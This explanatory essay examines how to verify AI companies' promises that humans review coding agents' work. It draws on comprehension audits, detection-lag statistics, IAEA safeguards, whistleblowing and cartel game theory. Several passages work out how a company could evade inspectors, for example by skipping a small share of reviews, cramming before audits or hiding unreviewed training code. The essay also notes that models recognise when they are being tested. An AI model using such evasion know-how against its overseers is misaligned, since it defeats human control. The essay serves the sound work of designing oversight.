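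An American judge has come closer to ruling on how much time a reviewer must spend. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Patients sued in July 2023, and Cigna answered that its doctors were the ones using the PxDx algorithm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this defence. The judge wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. California law separately requires a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make denials based on medical necessity, and the judge found that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

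The patients' claims are only allegations at this stage. The judge assumes they are true and, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains, decides only whether the patients have stated a plausible claim. In its later answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The case also shows how hard it is to prove cursory review without the other side's records. Three of the six patients lost the claims that depended on PxDx because a Cigna medical officer declared that the system hadn't handled their cases, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. The rest of the lawsuit has given the patients' lawyers far more access than most outsiders get. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026,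 and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The court has scheduled the trial for November 2027, more than four years after the patients sued.

Cigna's patients and Uber's drivers could at least go to court because somebody had refused them something. When an engineer approves a coding agent's change to training software without reading it, nobody outside the company is told, and probably nobody has grounds to sue.

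### Comments per thousand lines

Open-source projects let outsiders watch code review directly. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Contributors submit their changes as *pull requests*, and others can comment on particular lines before someone merges a request into the project.

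The researchers counted the merged requests that a person other than the author had formally reviewed. They also measured the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines of changed code. The table gives their figures for ordinary accounts. Its last two rows come from dividing their published totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traceable AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
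| Merged requests that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, in reviewed requests | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Lines per reviewed request | About 370 | About 600 | About 770 |
| Human comments per reviewed request | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

For requests without traceable AI use, the number of reviews changed little, but comments per line fell by more than half. Counting only reviews would miss that drop. Most of it came from the growing size of the requests. The average request contained roughly 65% more code, while reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each one. These reviewers resemble the engineer with 160 changes, who approves everything and can give each line less attention.

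Human review fell furthest for the 42 accounts Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators", which used automation to submit huge numbers of requests. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged requests in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. But the June figure was 44% in repositories active throughout the study, so much of the apparent decline came from changes in which projects the data covered.

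Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, because a reviewer may read good code closely and have nothing to add. Most merged requests got no comments on particular lines, even when people reviewed them. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers sensibly skip. AI reviewers may also be catching the small mistakes that people used to point out. Many uses of AI leave no trace, so the column without traces surely includes some AI-written code. Engineers inside a leading AI company may also review differently from open-source contributors.

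Bodkin and colleagues accept that such measures, whether they fall or stay stable, don't prove whether understanding is good or poor. They would use the measures to decide where to look more closely. They suggest that auditors inside a company could also study transcripts of engineers' sessions with agents to see how specific the instructions were and how often people questioned or inspected the result.

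### An oral exam for engineers

To find out directly whether anyone understands the work, Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*. In these, the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent expert, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. The audit covers a whole contribution, such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions, which may consist of hundreds of separate code changes. It works as follows:

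1. Auditors embedded in the company follow its research and choose a contribution, either at random or because something suggests that people aren't reading the work. They study the code, records and results without telling the people responsible.
2. They then call a meeting at short notice, which lasts perhaps ninety minutes. The contributors can use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers.
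3. The auditors ask about the design, how the software behaves, how the team made its decisions, and what the results were. At least one contributor must be able to answer on each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field struggles with that.
4. The contribution passes, passes on conditions, or fails. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures can cost a whole unit its authority to release anything.

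Contributors can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. A team that never turns up faces the same pause as one that fails. Individuals aren't supposed to be penalized for a bad result, so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented example, written with an AI model's help. A team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and a person reviewed every pull request. The team leader explains the design well. When the auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, the leader says the software excludes it. A colleague checks the code and finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could win. Nobody knows whether that has happened, and the team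 fails the audit.

Every approval in that example was in place, and the gap appeared only when the auditor asked a follow-up question. In a second invented case, an engineer has analysed a strange result badly and can't identify its cause, but knows what was done and why, and admits to not knowing the cause when questioned. The team passes with recommendations, because the audit tests understanding rather than the quality of the research.

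### Cost, cramming and better machines

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that two auditors would take about three months to complete a trial of 22 audits. If a tenth of contributions would fail an audit, a trial of that size has a 90% chance of catching at least one failure. The auditors would spend around 1,000 hours in total, or 45 hours per audit. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, less than the 25 engineers in the running example spend on review in a single day.

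Auditors need the same skills as the researchers they question, and few people have them. They also need long-term access to source code and unreleased work, which companies guard closely. If audits have real consequences, failing one could delay a company's model while a rival releases its own, so companies have good reason to prefer lenient auditors. Bodkin and colleagues say that, ideally, companies would not choose their own auditors.

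Contributors could also cram before meeting the auditors. The auditors try to prevent this by giving short notice, keeping their questions secret and looking for records that someone understood the work when they approved it. These precautions would probably catch a team that had read nothing for months, but they would work less well against a capable engineer who spends the night before having an AI model explain the code. A company could also assign one person per team to learn enough to pass, while everyone else approves changes without reading them. Even so, at least one person would understand the work, which clicking "approve" does not guarantee.

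No company has tried the method yet, and a trial might not settle whether it works. If the auditors found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the exam was too easy. A trial could at least test whether two auditors agree when they grade separately. Bodkin and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement.

A more basic objection is that human understanding may no longer be needed. In Anthropic's own tests, automated review caught more dangerous commands than people did, and some researchers openly aim to automate AI research without human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that automated review is adequate. They want human oversight to remain mandatory until a company can make a strong, evidence-based case that its systems are safe without it. They add that the advocates of full automation they discuss, including the startup Recursive, acknowledge that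 safety is unsolved.

This reply is convincing for now, but it doesn't show that human review works well. Catching dangerous commands is a narrower task than noticing that an experiment measures the wrong thing, and an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code. If automated review becomes better than human review at both tasks, companies should openly renegotiate their promises instead of quietly letting their engineers stop reading the code.

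People may also be unable to keep up. The audit makes this less likely because it covers whole contributions instead of single changes and doesn't require anyone to explain the inside of a neural network. But it does require people to understand thoroughly how the software behaves, which the team in the invented example did not. If agents keep producing more work, companies could pass a strict comprehension audit only by holding agents to a pace at which their engineers can learn what the agents have done, which would limit the speed of AI development.

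## How long would cheating go unnoticed?

A company that finds human review too slow may start accepting some of its agents' work without anyone understanding it. The *detection lag* is the time between the start of a violation and when others learn of it. If inspectors check work at random, simple probability gives a rough estimate of this lag. If the company hides the work from them, discovery depends on somebody disclosing it or on signs that outsiders can notice.

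### Seventeen checks a quarter

Suppose a company breaks its promise on a share *f* of its work, and an inspector picks pieces of work at random and always recognises a violation. One check misses with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, *n* of them all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues use this rule to work out how many comprehension audits, the oral exams for engineers, a company would need. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is a little under 0.01. They call 17 audits a "modest quarterly budget". If only 5% would fail, the company would need 45 audits for even a 90% chance.

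Finding the first case of cheating takes 1/f checks on average. The waits below are illustrative and assume 17 checks a quarter and a constant rate of cheating.

| Share of work in violation | Average checks until the first finding | Average wait | Wait for a 90% chance of a finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 4 | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 10% | 10 | Just under 2 months | 4 months |
| 5% | 20 | 3.5 months | 8 months |
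| 1% | 100 | 18 months | Almost 3.5 years |

A lucky cheater can go undetected for much longer than average. At 1%, there is still a 36% chance that the inspector will have found nothing after 18 months.

Cheating more slowly doesn't let a company get more unreviewed work past the inspector, though. Suppose its agent makes 400 changes a day, or about 25,000 a quarter, and each of the quarter's 17 checks covers one change, so the inspector checks about one change in 1,500. A company that skips review on 5% of changes skips 20 a day, and the inspector finds one after about 74 working days on average. A company that skips 1% skips four a day and goes unnoticed for about 370 working days on average. Both get roughly 1,500 unreviewed changes through before the inspector finds one.

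The number of unreviewed changes a company can get through grows with the agent's output. In Bodkin and colleagues' sample of open-source AI projects, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. If the agent's output grew as much and the inspector still made 17 checks, the company would get about 4,200 unreviewed changes through.

Shorter checks would help. A full comprehension audit takes the auditors about 45 hours. In the time they need for 17 audits, they could spend half an hour on each of about 1,500 single changes, and they would find a 1% violation in about four working days on average. In half an hour, an auditor can easily notice that nobody approved a change but can rarely establish whether the approver understood it, so an inspector would probably want many short checks and a few long ones.

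Inspectors also miss some of the violations they look at. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, accounts for this by combining the probability that inspectors select a defective item with the probability that their measurement identifies the defect. An auditor who recognises only half of the violations would take twice as long to find the first one.

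For events rather than objects, the IAEA also considers how long the evidence lasts. Approval logs can last for years, but an engineer may forget the reasons for a change within weeks. Auditors returning after a year could still count the approvals but would learn much less about what anyone had understood.

A company might also alter its records once it knew which changes the inspector had picked. The IAEA guards against this at plants that make nuclear fuel by having operators send their operating data to a "mailbox" in near real time and inspecting at short notice on random dates. An AI company could likewise submit a daily list of changes and approvals before anyone chose the sample, but it could still leave work off the list. Bodkin and colleagues accept that covert projects can escape their audits, but expect that a company wouldn't let a project use large amounts of computing power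 without tracking what it produced. That reassures a company's own management more than its rivals, because management may be helping to hide the project.

### When honest companies fail checks too

Honest companies would fail some checks too, although the argument so far treats one bad result as proof of cheating. An engineer might approve a change while half asleep, or an urgent repair might go in before anyone could read it.

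An honest company that fails 5% of checks will fail at least one of its 17 checks in 58% of quarters. A company that fails 10% of checks will fail at least one in 83% of quarters. A rival that saw a 50% chance of dealing with the company with the 10% failure rate should raise that estimate only to 59% after hearing that the company failed at least one check in a quarter.

The inspector therefore has to estimate the failure rate, which takes many more checks. Say the inspector wants to accuse an honest company no more than 5% of the time, and to catch a company with a 10% failure rate 90% of the time. A standard approximation gives the number of checks:

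n ≈ [1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 1.282 × √(0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 220

The figures 1.645 and 1.282 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and 10% risks of error. Over 220 checks, the honest company would fail about 11 and the other about 22, and the inspector would raise the alarm if a company failed more than 16. At 17 checks a quarter, 220 checks would take more than three years.

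Halving the difference roughly quadruples the work. Chance errors in a measured failure rate shrink with the square root of the number of checks, so an inspector needs four times as many checks to make the errors half as large. In the formula, the difference is squared and on the bottom. Telling 7.5% from 5% takes about 775 checks, or 11 years at the same pace. (That is 3.5 times as many, because a rate of 7.5% also varies slightly less than a rate of 10%.)

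These numbers are only illustrations, and the 5% is the least certain, because nobody knows yet how often an honest company would fail an audit. Inspectors would first have to estimate that rate, and the companies they used to estimate it might already be cheating.

The time needed also depends heavily on the choice of error rates. The IAEA generally keeps the chance of a false alarm small, for example 1%, because its staff have to investigate every apparent loss of material. At 1%, the inspector in the example would need about 320 checks, which would take nearly five years. But the IAEA doesn't always aim for a 90% chance of detection; it also commonly uses 20% and 50%. With a 50% chance of catching the worse company and 5% false alarms, about 51 checks are enough, which takes nine months. A 50% chance of detection might deter a company that had a lot to lose, but it wouldn't reassure a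 rival much.

Inspectors can do better by investigating each failure, as Bodkin and colleagues propose, rather than only counting it. If auditors traced one unread change to a manager's instruction to stop reading changes, they wouldn't need the other 219 checks. But if the engineers had gradually become careless, there would be no such instruction to find, and inspectors might have to wait for the statistics.

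### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Three years is too long only if a cheater can do something serious in that time. Nuclear inspection starts from this problem. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a *significant quantity* of material, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA then estimates the *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested everything else.

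Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the goals that the agency based on these times.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
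| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency may allow more time where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The goals help determine how often inspectors visit, but Cochran notes that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied because of limited resources and resistance from member countries.

Cochran thinks the conversion time for metal is about right, and estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But with a one-month detection goal, a state could finish the parts weeks before inspectors notice anything missing. Even a detection time of ten days would leave too little time for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff would have to write a report, and its board would have to consider it and then go to the UN Security Council. Cochran concludes that states without nuclear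 weapons shouldn't be allowed to have a significant quantity of such material at all.

Cochran says the books at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel are typically off by 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium that passes through. At a small plant handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is between half and one significant quantity. A state could hide a steady theft of that size in the normal measurement error. A company could similarly hide skipped reviews among its honest lapses.

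Nuclear inspectors have had a large advantage because a state that starts from nothing needs years to build a bomb. This gave inspectors and intelligence agencies time to discover programmes they had missed at first. According to Baker, the weapons programmes behind the undeclared facilities that inspectors missed all either came to light or ended before producing a weapon.

### What would the deadline be for AI?

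For AI, the closest thing to conversion time is probably the time a lapse in oversight takes to cause something the company can't easily undo. Bodkin and colleagues point out that when a flaw in research software ends up in a trained model, nobody may notice it, and fixing it means retraining the model. If a training run takes 100 days, an inspector has just over three months from its start to find the unreviewed changes before the model is finished. An inspector making 17 checks a quarter would have a 90% chance of finding one within three months only if the company had skipped review on at least about 13% of its work.

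Rivals care about how far ahead a cheater gets before it is caught. Wasil and colleagues say that verification should ideally reveal a violation before a country gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage in AI. Suppose that dropping human review makes a company's research 20% faster. After 3.5 months, the average time it takes to catch a company that skips 5% of its reviews, the company would be about three weeks ahead. After the three years or so that 220 checks take, it would be nearly eight months ahead. These figures probably overstate the gain from small-scale cheating, since a company that skips 5% of its reviews would save less time than one that skips them all.

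A lead matters more when the whole field is moving faster. If progress is now twice as fast as in 2024, which is about what METR estimated for Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, an eight-month lead contains as much progress as a 16-month lead did then. A one-year detection goal that seemed adequate in 2024 would have to shrink to six months to limit a cheater to the same amount of progress. The IAEA hasn't had this problem, since the conversion times in its 2022 glossary are the same as those Cochran examined in 2005. An AI agreement would need a goal that inspectors could shorten as research sped up, perhaps by reviewing it with each new generation of models.

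Detecting cheating within three months seems a reasonable goal for a company that trains a major new model a few times a year, though three months may soon be too long. Seventeen deep audits a quarter could not be relied on to find cheating that quickly unless it was widespread. Many short checks could, if the violations were in work that inspectors could see.

### Who might talk

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden AI research. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective against secret projects. Inspectors would face a similar problem in finding hidden unreviewed work, although the work itself may be ordinary.

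A whistleblower can reveal things that no sample can, such as where a hidden copy of the training code is, who ordered the reviews to stop, and when. The American scheme that rewarded the Merrill Lynch informants pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher adds that an offer of asylum could extend to a whistleblower's family. Payments don't help if the employer can stop people from making contact, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly talk to employees in person.

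How long cheating goes unnoticed depends on how many people know about it. If 25 engineers know that reviews have stopped and each has a 2% chance of reporting it each year, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is about 40%. If only five know, the chance is about 10%. The 2% is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the engineers act independently, which colleagues at the same employer do not.

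Fewer people may know about cheating in future. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. As AI takes over research, a project will need fewer people. Baker and colleagues expect that some will remain, including people who oversee the AI, especially where rules require a lot of oversight. But a company that breaks an oversight commitment removes those overseers. Its former reviewers might still expose it, but a new project that never had reviewers would have very few human witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that AIs doing engineering work could be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The company could remove this training, though the staff who removed it would then also know about the cheating.

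Interviews can also catch people who don't want to talk, because a group may struggle to tell the same false story. A weaker option is to have at least five employees from different parts of the company sign a statement that no violation is taking place. Scher considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheater. It might work better against a careless company, since an employee who has to sign may check first.

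### What spies and benchmarks could notice

Intelligence agencies can look for hiring, chip rentals and revealing messages, but Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips. Scher cites an analysis of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had come up with about half of them using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A company could let agents rewrite a hidden copy of its training code on a similar scale, and nobody could detect the work from its electricity use.

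Using the results in a large model would take far more chips, which gives outsiders another chance to notice, but not every chip is accounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. The 100-day training run in the earlier example needed 29,000 chips, about 3% of that million. *How to Catch a GPU* describes hiding a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s as difficult but doesn't rule it out.

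However, an oversight violation doesn't require a hidden site. A company can train on its declared chips with software that nobody has reviewed, and intelligence agencies would need the company's messages or a source inside it to find out. Leaked documents can be excellent evidence of scale, as Cigna's spreadsheet was, but they depend on somebody deciding to leak them, which took over ten years in Cigna's case.

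Rivals might also notice that a company's models are improving suspiciously fast. Scher includes looking for unexplained gains in ability among the 28 methods, but says that such gains can only show that further investigation is needed. Researchers can't yet predict well how much a given amount of computing power and research will improve a model, so they can't say how capable a compliant company's models should be. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Baker and colleagues warn that the wider effects of a violation could take longer to appear if the company uses its best models only in-house. They also warn that people might not be able to tell quickly whether an advance came from ordinary work, permitted AI or forbidden AI.

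METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, but its estimates of the company's acceleration still varied so widely that they would not have revealed a 20% gain from skipping reviews. Fast output can therefore justify an inspection, but it is weak evidence of cheating.

### A secret that tens of thousands kept

The Soviet biological weapons programme's violation of the international ban stayed largely hidden for over a decade, despite many potential whistleblowers and at least one very conspicuous sign. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to set up a large new one, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Both countries then joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which was signed on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March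 1975 (*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*). The convention banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons but created no inspectorate.

The programme was well disguised. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that appeared to belong to the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and a civilian drug-making complex called Biopreparat. The government created Biopreparat in April 1974, and it employed at least 30,000 people.

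In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts what followed. A Russian magazine reported in November that an explosion at the facility had released deadly bacteria, and Western agencies alleged a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. In June 1980 the authorities told residents that contaminated meat from illegal market stalls had caused the outbreak, and had more than 100 stray dogs and other animals killed. They refused to let independent scientists investigate. Some outsiders believed the meat story, and the argument over the cause continued for years.

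The programme's full scale became clear only when senior scientists defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had worked for Biopreparat, reached Britain in 1989 and described it as ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second most senior scientist, confirmed this after defecting to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had resulted from an accident at the military facility.

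The first public sign of a violation came almost five years after the convention took effect, the first senior witness after 14 years, and the admission after 17. If Biopreparat had 30,000 staff from its founding until 1989, there was roughly one senior defection for every 450,000 person-years of work. At that rate, 25 engineers could keep a secret almost indefinitely.

Cheating by AI companies in open societies should leak much sooner. Their engineers can resign, travel and talk to journalists, whereas Soviet scientists risked prison and couldn't easily leave the country. A government running a secret AI project could impose some of the same restrictions, though, and would need far fewer people. Such a project would also be less likely to cause an accident that killed dozens of people in a city and left a pattern of deaths for doctors to study.

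Sverdlovsk also suggests that detection lag should be counted past the first good evidence. Western governments had strong grounds for suspicion in 1980 but couldn't prove their case. Volkswagen similarly spent 18 months explaining away road tests of its cars. Even the defectors' evidence left some questions open. According to *Nuclear blindness*, the United States and Britain were certain enough the programme was continuing that they openly challenged the new Russian government as late as 1993. At the end of the decade, Western experts still hadn't been able to visit some of the Ministry of Defence's facilities and didn't know what had happened to the work there.

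## Can the threat of retaliation keep the promise?

Even if cheating stays hidden for months, the consequences of discovery can outweigh the gains. Economists have studied this trade-off mainly in cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep their prices high. Where cartels are illegal, no court will enforce the agreement, so the members depend largely on the threat of retaliation. Most promises of human oversight also have no enforcer.

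### How late can punishment come?

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two parties does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both comply. Suppose two AI companies have promised that engineers will review every change their agents make. The table gives invented monthly benefits for one company.

| | Its rival complies | Its rival cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
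| The company complies | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| The company cheats | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A company that faced this choice only once would cheat. Because the choice comes up every month, each company can follow a *trigger strategy*, complying until it sees a violation and then retaliating. In the harshest version, the retaliating company drops its own oversight for good, and both companies get the payoff P from then on.

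The strength of this threat depends on the *discount factor*, d, which is the value today of a benefit of 1 received next month. Here we take d = 0.95, which makes a benefit a year away worth 54% of the same benefit today. Most businesses are much more patient than this, but AI companies may expect their rivalry to change quickly. For example, a 2% monthly discount for impatience and a 3% chance each month that the rivalry ends give d = 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.95.

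If a violation stays hidden for L months, the condition for deterring it follows in four steps:

1. A company that always complies earns R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R ÷ (1 − d).
2. A company that starts cheating today earns T for L months and P ever after. That adds up to [T(1 − dᴸ) + P × dᴸ] ÷ (1 − d).
3. Complying is at least as good if R ≥ T(1 − dᴸ) + P × dᴸ.
4. Rearranging gives dᴸ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

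With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Raising 0.95 to the power of the number of months gives 0.5 at 13.5 months, so the threat works if the rival notices the cheating within that time. If cheating alone brings 12 a month instead of 5, the right-hand side rises to 9 ÷ 11, or about 0.82, and the rival must notice within 3.9 months.

Inspectors might need about three years to tell a 10% failure rate from the 5% expected of an honest party, which would be too long in both cases. In a faster race, where the monthly chance that the rivalry ends is 10% instead of 3%, the limits would fall to 5.5 and 1.6 months.

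All this assumes that retaliation still hurts when it comes. Suppose a cheater has secretly built such a lead that it earns Q a month even after its rival retaliates. Q then replaces P in the condition:

dᴸ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − Q)

If Q is 3, the same as R, the right-hand side is 1. Any lag makes dᴸ less than 1, so no lag is short enough for the threat to work. A larger Q weakens the threat further.

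A lead takes time to build, though. If dropping review makes research 20% faster, the cheater needs five months to get one month ahead. If a one-month lead were enough to make punishment harmless, inspectors would have to find the violation within five months, even where the original condition allowed 13.5 months.

### Cheating a little

A company can also skip review on only a share *x* of its changes. Suppose this earns it an extra g × x a month, where g = T − R, and the chance of discovery in any month is k × x². The chance could grow with the square of x because, when x is small, an inspector who picks a change at random is less likely to find an unreviewed one, and more likely to mistake it for an honest lapse if they do find one.

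Discovery costs the company 2 a month, the difference between R and P, from the next month onwards. Today that loss is worth:

2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 38

Cheating therefore pays as long as g × x is greater than 38 × k × x², which means as long as:

x < g ÷ (38 × k)

A harsher penalty reduces the amount of cheating that is worthwhile, but never to zero. Halving the amount halves the gain but quarters the risk of retaliation, so when the amount is small enough, the gain outweighs the expected penalty.

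Suppose k is 0.5, so a company that skips all review has a 50% chance of being discovered each month. With T = 5, the company gains by skipping up to about 10% of reviews, and gains most by skipping about 5%. With T = 12, it gains by skipping up to 47%, and gains most at about 17%. If the company's agent makes 400 changes a day, a rival that relied only on the threat of retaliation would have to tolerate 20 unreviewed changes a day when T = 5 and 68 when T = 12.

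Nobody has measured k for human oversight, or shown that the chance of discovery grows with the square of x. If it grew in proportion to x, small violations would be no more attractive than large ones, and with these numbers no violation of any size would be worthwhile. Inspectors could bring the relationship closer to proportional by making each violation recognisable on its own. For example, a company's systems could block any change that lacks an engineer's signature. That would make a missing approval harder to pass off as an honest lapse, but it wouldn't help with approvals signed without reading the change.

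The parties could also promise less. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) argues that a cartel that detects cheating slowly and incompletely must set its prices not much above the competitive level, so that members gain little by undercutting them. The cartel could also limit the agreement to areas where it can enforce the terms efficiently. Similarly, AI companies might promise careful review of only the riskiest tenth of their agents' changes. They would gain less safety if everyone complied, but they would also have less reason to cheat.

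### Secret discounts and bad luck

A member of Stigler's cartel cheats by secretly offering a customer a discount. Its rivals don't see the price, only that they have lost a customer, which also happens for innocent reasons. They must decide how many losses are too many to be chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the rivals to a gambler who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds and loses 20. That might be bad luck, but a gambler who lost 400 of 1,000 would conclude that the die was unfair.

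Stigler thought that inspecting a seller's accounts gave only limited assurance, and that ultimately nothing could replace learning the prices from the buyers. An oversight commitment has no equivalent of the buyer, who is outside the company but knows how it treated each transaction. Stigler also expected a price-cutter to claim innocence or, if nobody would believe that, to "blame a disobedient subordinate". An AI company could likewise blame an engineer who approved changes without reading them.

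Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could enforce its agreement when demand is uncertain. Members see the market price but not one another's output, so a low price may mean that a member has produced too much or that customers wanted less. The members can still deter cheating if they all start a price war whenever the price falls below a certain level, and return to high prices later.

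If the threat works, nobody cheats, so every price war follows bad luck. The members know this but have to fight the war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they did not respond to low prices.

This could greatly reduce human oversight. Suppose our two companies can't see each other's reviewers and instead watch for a public warning sign, such as a model that improves suspiciously fast. The sign appears in 5% of months when both comply and in 25% when one of them cheats. With T = 5, they could deter cheating by both dropping their oversight for nine months whenever the sign appeared. On average, they would comply for 20 months and then stop for nine. Even if neither ever cheated, they would spend almost a third of the time without the oversight they had promised, and longer if they needed time to rebuild their review teams. With T = 12, even permanent retaliation would not deter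 cheating.

The best-known evidence for such price wars comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways in the 1880s. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 and rejected the hypothesis that prices and quantities moved as they did without any switches between cooperation and price war. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) re-examined the cartel and found some support for Green and Porter's theory. *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009) found that unexpected shocks in commodity markets had triggered the unstable periods, which fits the idea that members punished one another for bad luck.

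These studies all concern the same cartel, so they amount to a single case. *The JEC Revisited* suggests that the railways' heavy debts may also have weakened the cartel, and notes that a cartel of express companies in the same period, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns. A company under pressure to repay debt cares more about this month's income, which lowers its discount factor. An AI company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres might likewise find it harder to keep a costly promise.

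### Why quick retaliation can backfire

If companies could see each other's violations perfectly, retaliating sooner would always strengthen the threat. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that this is not always true when the evidence is noisy, because a company that reacts quickly has less evidence to go on and will make more mistakes.

Suppose inspectors make six checks a month. An honest company fails 5% of them, and a cheating company fails 25%. The companies could judge the results every month or judge a year's results together.

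| | Judging 6 checks every month | Judging 72 checks once a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures that trigger retaliation | 2 or more | 10 or more |
| Chance of punishing an honest company within a year | 33% | Under 1% |
| Chance of catching a cheater | 47% each month | About 99% at the end of the year |
| Time a cheater has | About two months on average | Up to a year |

Annual judgement is far more accurate. With T = 5, punishment can wait 13.5 months, so annual judgement also comes soon enough, but with T = 12 it comes much too late.

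Accumulating results over the year works only if companies don't see them early. A company that knew in September that it had passed all 54 checks so far could cheat for the rest of the year with little risk of reaching ten failures. Inspectors should therefore keep the running total secret, unless they find something too dangerous to leave until the end of the year.

Whether retaliation can sustain cooperation also depends on the kind of evidence available. Pearce and colleagues considered events that arrive at random. When parties can act very frequently, they can't sustain any cooperation if the only informative events are good news, which comes more often when everyone cooperates, but they can sustain limited cooperation if the events are bad news. Leaks, accidents and failed audits are all bad news, so oversight falls under the more hopeful case.

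The outlook is worse when the evidence consists of small, continuous fluctuations. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), proved that two companies selling identical goods cannot collude if three conditions hold:

- noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events;
- the companies can respond to it quickly;
- the information depends on their total output, not on what each one did.

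Letting the companies pay each other doesn't make the agreement hold. The result applies even where anyone looking at the price could tell whether the companies were colluding. The companies would judge each tiny new movement in the price, and would start so many price wars by mistake that they would lose the benefits of cooperating. Sannikov and Skrzypacz extend the result to partnerships in which the outcome depends on the partners' combined effort.

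Rivals who watched only the overall pace of AI progress would come close to meeting all three conditions. Progress is noisy, a company can stop human review within minutes, and faster progress across the industry doesn't reveal who cheated.

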